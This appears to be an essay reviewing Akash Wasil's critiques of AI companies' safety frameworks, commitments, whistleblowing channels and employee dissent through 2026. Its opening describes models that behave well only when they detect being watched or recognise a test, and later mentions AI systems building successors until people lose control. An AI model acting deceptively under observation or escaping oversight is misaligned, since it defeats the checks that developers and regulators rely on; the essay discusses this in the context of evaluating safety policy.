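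A developer could offer evidence about a model's behaviour, internal workings or training. For evidence about internal workings, Wasil and colleagues described a test in which a developer is given models that behave identically on the chosen inputs. Some of these models follow instructions only when they detect signs of being watched, and the developer has to identify the deceptive ones using tools that look inside the models. Regulators could also ask about security, emergency plans and safety culture, meaning how an organisation and its members deal with concerns about safety and security.

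Testing a model's behaviour would not be enough on its own. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 tries, a tester needs about 300,000 tries without one, because (1 − 1/100,000)^300,000 is about 0.05. The tries must also resemble real use, since a model that can recognise a test and behave well during it would pass all 300,000.

So the proposal depends on understanding models from the inside, and the authors admitted that this research had not yet produced anything that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case. As of 2024, the blunt critic was close to right about the most capable models, because a developer that took the strictest limits seriously would have had to stop. I don't think this refutes Wasil, who believed that companies should stop when they cannot show that continuing is safe, but it makes the difference between a burden of proof and a ban smaller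 than he suggested.

### OpenAI's framework and Google DeepMind's

Wasil was kinder to OpenAI in *OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* (2024). He praised the policy's name because it made readers ask what they should be prepared for, whereas "responsible scaling" implied that scaling could be responsible. He estimated about an 80% chance that policymakers and other non-experts would find it much clearer than Anthropic's. He also liked the policy's examples of tests and its emergency drills.

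OpenAI's framework had four levels of risk, and the company promised not to release a "high" risk model or further develop a "critical" one until safeguards had brought the risk down. Wasil pointed out that this promise was only as good as the safeguards. OpenAI might train a model until it stopped failing the tests, or it might wait for a real advance in understanding, and the framework did not specify which it required. He asked OpenAI to give examples of sufficient safeguards or admit that it did not have any yet. He was especially worried about a "high" risk model that could do new machine learning research, since OpenAI could still use it internally, and it might speed up the development of its successors. He also wanted more frequent drills and commitments on protecting model weights, where he thought Anthropic had done better.

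Wasil wanted the chair of OpenAI's safety advisory group and the head of its preparedness team each to have a veto over developing or releasing a model. A commenter raised the problem that a company will choose different people for a job once the job carries a veto. A perceptive person who has to persuade others may be more useful than a compliant one who could block a release but never sees a reason to.

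OpenAI later moved closer to Wasil's position on some points, but not on the veto. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the critical threshold, regardless of release plans. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* added reports on how well safeguards work. The advisory group reviews those reports and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

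Wasil said less about Google DeepMind. In late 2023 he passed on a rumour that it was working on a policy and might struggle to get Google to endorse one. The policy appeared in May 2024, and Stein-Perlman summarised it in a post titled *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*. The policy listed seven dangerous capability levels and called for tests that would give warning well before a model reached one. But according to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post from the same month, Google promised only to make a plan once a warning appeared, while Anthropic promised to pause unless specified safeguards were in place. Wasil's criticisms that month covered all three companies' policies together.

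### Seoul, and who gets to check

At a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

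After a LessWrong commenter listed what separates an RSP from other voluntary promises, Wasil reduced most of the list to a single promise that a company would not cross a given red line until it had published a new policy and given the public a set time to scrutinise it. He said that no existing policy met this standard. Anthropic came closest, since it would publish a new policy before scaling to ASL-4, but he did not believe it had promised the public any time to examine it. Under all the existing policies, the company's leaders would decide when safeguards were sufficient, without committing to explain their reasoning.

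He thought such promises could still be useful foundations for regulation and would matter if governments checked them. The Center for AI Safety, his former employer, drew a similar conclusion in the headline of its *AI Safety Newsletter #36*, "Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient".

The companies' record on the Seoul promise was mixed. METR's *Common Elements* (2025) counted twelve published policies in March 2025, a month after the deadline. Ten came from the original sixteen signatories, and xAI's was a draft. When the deadline arrived, one forum commenter asked whether a policy fulfilled a commitment if its disclaimers seemed to let the company drop its promises when others were doing worse or its commercial interests required it.

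Outsiders can't check much of this from published documents, so employees are best placed to notice a broken promise. In May 2024 Anthropic announced that staff could anonymously report concerns about the RSP to its Responsible Scaling Officer. Wasil thought this was great and that other companies should copy it. He then asked where worried staff could go outside the company, and suggested that Anthropic name officials at the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Commerce.

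Hatfield-Dodds replied that this seemed "more like a question for governments than for Anthropic". The whistleblower programmes at the US securities regulator and tax agency work regardless of what a company says it allows, and he thought it would be cool if the government's AI Safety Institute had one too. He was not personally worried about the RSP, and did not see why a government would intervene over a company's voluntary promise. If he had concerns about a promise made to a government, he would look up the responsible body and, if in doubt, start with the Commerce Department's whistleblower office or the institute.

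Wasil largely accepted this and narrowed his question. He cared less about reports that a company was breaking its own policy than about having a way to warn the government of any AI danger to national security, even if no company had broken a promise. He guessed that existing programmes were the best option, but wondered whether their staff knew enough about AI to recognise a serious warning.

When another commenter asked to see the reporting policy, Hatfield-Dodds answered that publishing a policy proves little about whether a company follows it. He said that Anthropic did follow its policy, and that he had no agreement preventing him from criticising the company. He also mentioned the staff time needed to review internal documents before release and the risk that someone would seize on a misreading. The commenter mostly accepted this and suggested, as a compromise, that an outside auditor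 read the policy and publish an opinion. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) later called for much stronger whistleblower protections, so that the public could be confident companies were following their policies.

### Version 3

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version of its policy, dropping the first version's central promise to unilaterally stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A commenter on Hubinger's post had asked for nearly the same separation in 2023, so that companies could show how much stricter they would be if others joined them.

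Anthropic also published a roadmap of safety goals, which it said were not hard commitments. It added regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some circumstances. It explained that tests often gave ambiguous results, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the requirements for the highest levels alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping while its competitors raced ahead. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

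Much of this supports what Wasil wrote in 2023. He had said that RSPs offered no way to handle a race without government intervention, and competition was one of the main reasons Anthropic gave for the change. He had also asked the company to admit that voluntary commitments were inadequate, and it comes much closer to doing so in version 3. The risk reports partly meet his request that leaders explain their reasoning. But his central demand was that companies specify a result that would make them stop, and Anthropic now promises less on that point than it did when he called its commitments "bare minimum".

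## Can employees and outside critics hold AI companies to account?

Companies write their own safety policies and do much of their lobbying in private, so other people have to notice bad behaviour and speak up about it. Wasil thinks too few people do. In a 2024 forum post he called criticism of AI companies "an under-incentivized public good". Everyone benefits when a critic exposes a broken promise or a bad argument, but the critic alone bears the burden.

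### What criticism costs the critic

The clearest risk of criticising AI companies is to one's career. Many people who go into AI safety hope to work at one of these companies, where the pay is high and they would be close to the technology they worry about. They believe that a reputation for criticising the companies would ruin their chances, and Wasil thought they were right. Strong criticism therefore comes mostly from people who have already given up on working there.

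Funding adds to the pressure. The companies and Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Karnofsky had worked, controlled a very large share of the field's money. Wasil thought Open Philanthropy mainly backed strategies that suited the companies. He noticed that people talked differently about the companies and Open Philanthropy when money became scarcer.

Groups that criticised the companies, or wanted to take their case to the public and policymakers, also got a bad name among effective altruists, who called them "unilateralist" or "not serious". Wasil accepted that many of the doubts about these groups were genuine, but he thought people made more of them when a group was openly critical. Employers in the field also hire for "good judgment", which is so subjective that people become afraid to disagree with the prevailing view. Wasil found it easier to criticise the companies after spending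 time in London and Washington, away from the San Francisco Bay Area. He admitted that someone who moved in the opposite direction might also find it easier to criticise the views they had left behind.

Stein-Perlman replied that he would rather call this work evaluation than criticism. He wrote that it should track the truth, and that it often helps to notice what companies do well. He said senior people in AI safety had been overwhelmingly positive about AI Lab Watch, though he knew he was more likely to hear from those who liked it. He was also fairly sure that Open Philanthropy liked good criticism of the companies. But he agreed that people often stay quiet because they fear harm to themselves, their organisation or their associates.

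Wasil warned that people who try to be objective can forget that their surroundings favour some conclusions, though he did not object to aiming for the truth. He suggested that AI Lab Watch had been well received partly because criticising the companies was becoming less taboo, and partly because a detailed scorecard did not threaten them much, least of all Anthropic, which ranked first. He expected a worse reception for someone who rejected the whole idea of responsible scaling policies.

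This is plausible, but it makes his theory hard to test, because he can explain a warm reception by saying the critic was harmless. A fair test would compare equally accurate critics who differ only in how much they threaten the companies, but people disagree about who is accurate. Stein-Perlman, for example, thought most complaints about the advocacy of Conjecture, an AI safety company, were legitimate. Wasil had heard nothing about it that he found particularly concerning, and suspected that Conjecture got extra scrutiny because it was pushing for things that would hurt the larger companies.

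### Neel Nanda and the problem of deference

Contracts can also stop former employees from criticizing a company. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, Neel Nanda confirmed in 2024 that he had signed a secret non-disparagement agreement when he left Anthropic in mid-2022, after six months there. He received a cash payment, and Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to advise him. When the matter came up on LessWrong, he asked the company to release him, and it did. An Anthropic co-founder wrote that the company would not enforce such agreements against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

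The agreement had allowed Nanda to report crimes to the police and breaches of regulations to a regulator. Those exceptions would not have helped much with the behaviour Wasil asks about, since a company can lobby against a good law without breaking any rule.

Once free to speak, Nanda had few criticisms of Anthropic. He broadly admired it and would seriously consider going back. His main criticism was that it might be making the race worse by advancing AI capabilities, and that it undervalued clear public positions on this. When a commenter asked what he knew about its policy work, Nanda said he had heard only gossip. He had been "somewhat sad" to hear Clark and Amodei say, as he understood them, that it was too early to regulate, and surprised because he thought they expected powerful AI fairly soon. He was not confident in this view because policy was not his area.

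Wasil explained why he worried about deference. People had once offered the reassurance that Anthropic's technical researchers would quit or blow the whistle if the company went badly wrong. That depends on the researchers being able to tell. If Anthropic were misleading lawmakers or weakening regulation, Wasil thought, many of its own researchers would not know. Others might get a bad impression and then remind themselves that they were not policy experts. He was concerned about Anthropic's rhetoric, about rumours that it had acted against SB 1047, and about how little he had seen it propose beyond voluntary commitments, but he did not say there was a strong case that it was sabotaging policy.

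The commenter who had questioned Nanda also said that a surprising number of people at the best AI policy organisations thought Anthropic's policy work did more harm than good, while Anthropic's staff still assumed that their policy team was doing well. This is hearsay from people who wanted stricter rules than Anthropic did, but it fits Wasil's account of how a researcher could stay loyal without being dishonest.

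Nanda thought it quite possible that Anthropic was doing more harm than good overall, and he thought the same of almost any important organisation in a complicated situation. He would still bet that it would push for more of the policies he supported than any other AI company, even if it pushed less than he wanted. The commenter doubted this and had yet to hear of a proposed regulation that Anthropic had not resisted. Anthropic has since supported one, SB 53, which OpenAI opposed.

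Wasil compared AI companies with the best they could do. He did not call a company responsible just because it was better than its rivals or "net positive", meaning that the world is better off with the company than without it. For example, a company that does slightly more good than harm is net positive, but it falls far short of its best if it could do ten times as much good by campaigning for a strict law. Wasil was not sure exactly where to set the bar for responsibility, but he put it well above "(barely) net positive in expectation".

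His standard is harder to apply, because critics have to estimate what a company could have achieved and what it would have lost by trying. But it is better suited to holding companies to account. A technical employee who has decided that their company is net positive may see no need to ask about its lobbying, even though asking might be one of the most useful things they could do.

### Should safety-minded staff leave for government?

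After several people left OpenAI in 2024, Wasil suggested that more company staff should consider moving to government or policy work. He did not want everyone to go, but he would have liked everyone on the companies' governance teams, and many of their technical researchers, to spend at least two hours writing down their alternatives and to think very seriously about leaving. He argued that company staff had already worked a lot on internal governance, where competition limited what they could achieve, while governments still did not know what to do about AI. He thought a former insider could explain specific dangers to national security officials.

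One reader feared "evaporative cooling", in which the people most serious about safety leave first and the companies end up with almost none of them. Wasil agreed this would be a problem if a very large number left, but thought too few were leaving at the time. Companies pay more, move faster and carry more prestige than government, and a government job often means relocating. He expected these advantages to keep too many safety-minded people in the companies whatever he said. He also thought the case for staying was stronger at OpenAI, which had just lost several such people, than at Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

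Another reader saw nothing dishonourable about staying at a company until a government offer arrived with a start date, since government hiring is slow. Neither reader disputed that government needed such people more. Wasil's proposal has a drawback for accountability, however. Someone who leaves can speak more freely and help officials ask better questions, but can no longer see what the company is doing. The proposal works best if some people leave and others stay and are willing to talk.

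### Joe Carlsmith joins Anthropic

In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he was taking a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that AI would destroy humanity's future. He did not think that Anthropic or anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, or that benefits such as better medicine justified the risk. He also thought no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He wanted governments and companies to coordinate so that nobody built superintelligence until people understood far better how to do it safely.

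Carlsmith thought Anthropic was probably doing more good than harm, and did not conclude that it should shut down on its own. He reasoned that a leading company can share evidence of danger and support good regulation, though he was wary of counting on this where it would cost Anthropic a lot commercially. He also said he didn't know the details of its policy advocacy, and might well have pushed harder for regulation himself. So even an unusually frank new employee who had thought about AI risk for years could not tell readers in detail what his employer was asking governments for.

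Wasil replied with a list of quotations from the post. He thought it would be valuable to ask Anthropic's policy team or leaders whether they agreed with these statements and planned to prioritize them when talking to policymakers and the public. Many Anthropic employees seemed to him to hold such views, but these did not appear to guide the company's lobbying. He had no idea how the policy team made its decisions. He suggested that if the team valued other staff's opinions, employees could speak out about their beliefs, ask for more information about the company's dealings with policymakers, and raise the subject with the policy team and leadership.

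Neither Carlsmith nor anyone from Anthropic's policy team answered in the thread, though Carlsmith replied to other readers. One asked why he had not signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. He said he was still working out what kind of public support such a ban should require.

Carlsmith had negotiated the right to publish without Anthropic's approval, except when writing about his work there, as long as he made clear that he was speaking for himself. A reader objected to his accepting shares in the company, since he might lose a fortune by concluding that a model was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, but decided to accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it. Another Anthropic employee thought that shares had little effect on their own judgment compared with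 friends, status and the wish not to hurt colleagues' feelings. If so, giving up the shares would remove only a small part of the pressure, and the rest is much like what Wasil had described among people outside the companies.

### Anthropic's statement on slowing down

In June 2026 Anthropic published a statement much closer to what Wasil wanted. *When AI builds itself*, by Clark and Marina Favaro, is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic had not reached that point, but Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase. If AI systems went on to build their successors, small faults in their behaviour might accumulate until people lost control of the systems.

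Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most capable AI. It promised research and action to help build the systems that a credible pause would need, above all ways for developers to check that others had stopped. It also promised to bring policymakers, researchers and other companies together in the following months and to publish the results. It "expected" that it would slow down or pause if the checking systems existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

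Wasil called this probably the best statement on AI risk from any leading AI company in recent memory. It resembles the conditional offer he had requested in April 2023. But only the research and the meetings are firm promises. The pause is an expectation that depends on systems nobody has built, and Anthropic left open what would trigger it, what would end it and who would decide. The company acknowledged that a credible pause would require answers to all of these questions, and that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

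The work also belongs to a different part of the company from the one Wasil had asked about. Earlier that year Anthropic had put Clark in charge of a new research body, the Anthropic Institute, and made Sarah Heck head of the public policy team. The priorities it listed for her team included transparency, export controls and infrastructure, with no mention of a slowdown.

Others were less impressed than Wasil. Scientific American noted that the statement came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and that sceptics could read such warnings as business strategy. In a LessWrong discussion also titled *When AI builds itself*, one reader found it "pretty heartening" that the company was in effect asking someone to stop everyone. Someone replied by suggesting a promise with a penalty, such as letting anyone who gave Anthropic $100 billion sue if it broke or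 changed its scaling policy within five years. Another reader objected that a company racing towards self-improving AI without knowing how to control it cannot excuse itself by pointing to worse competitors.

### Do employees speak out?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to deliberately control the pace of automated AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown now. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz (blogging as thezvi) shared an early count of signatories by company, which used LinkedIn figures for the number of staff.

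| Company | Signers | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

In 2023 Wasil found no Anthropic employees among the signers of the Future of Life Institute's letter. The change is large, but signing the 2026 statement took less courage, because Amodei and Clark also signed it and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, thought the wording still understated the danger.

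Some signers went further in their own names. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said survival required a coordinated slowdown. Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, also signed, and called having the option to change pace "obviously good". In a separate forum discussion, one commenter had doubted that even 50 company employees would publicly say they would rather everyone stopped. The statement doesn't refute this, since most signers committed only to preparing for a slowdown.

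That September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. According to Fortune (2026), he thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first". Earlier public resignations over safety had mostly targeted OpenAI. Hubinger, who now leads Anthropic's alignment science research, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

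Given Wasil's argument about careers, one would not expect such a reply from a senior employee who was staying. The argument may apply better to people who still hope to be hired. His worry about deference still holds, because Coxon and Hubinger were talking about the race and the lack of a plan, which researchers can see from where they work, and neither accused the policy team of misleading lawmakers.

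Coxon's warning reached Congress quickly. Fortune reported that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.
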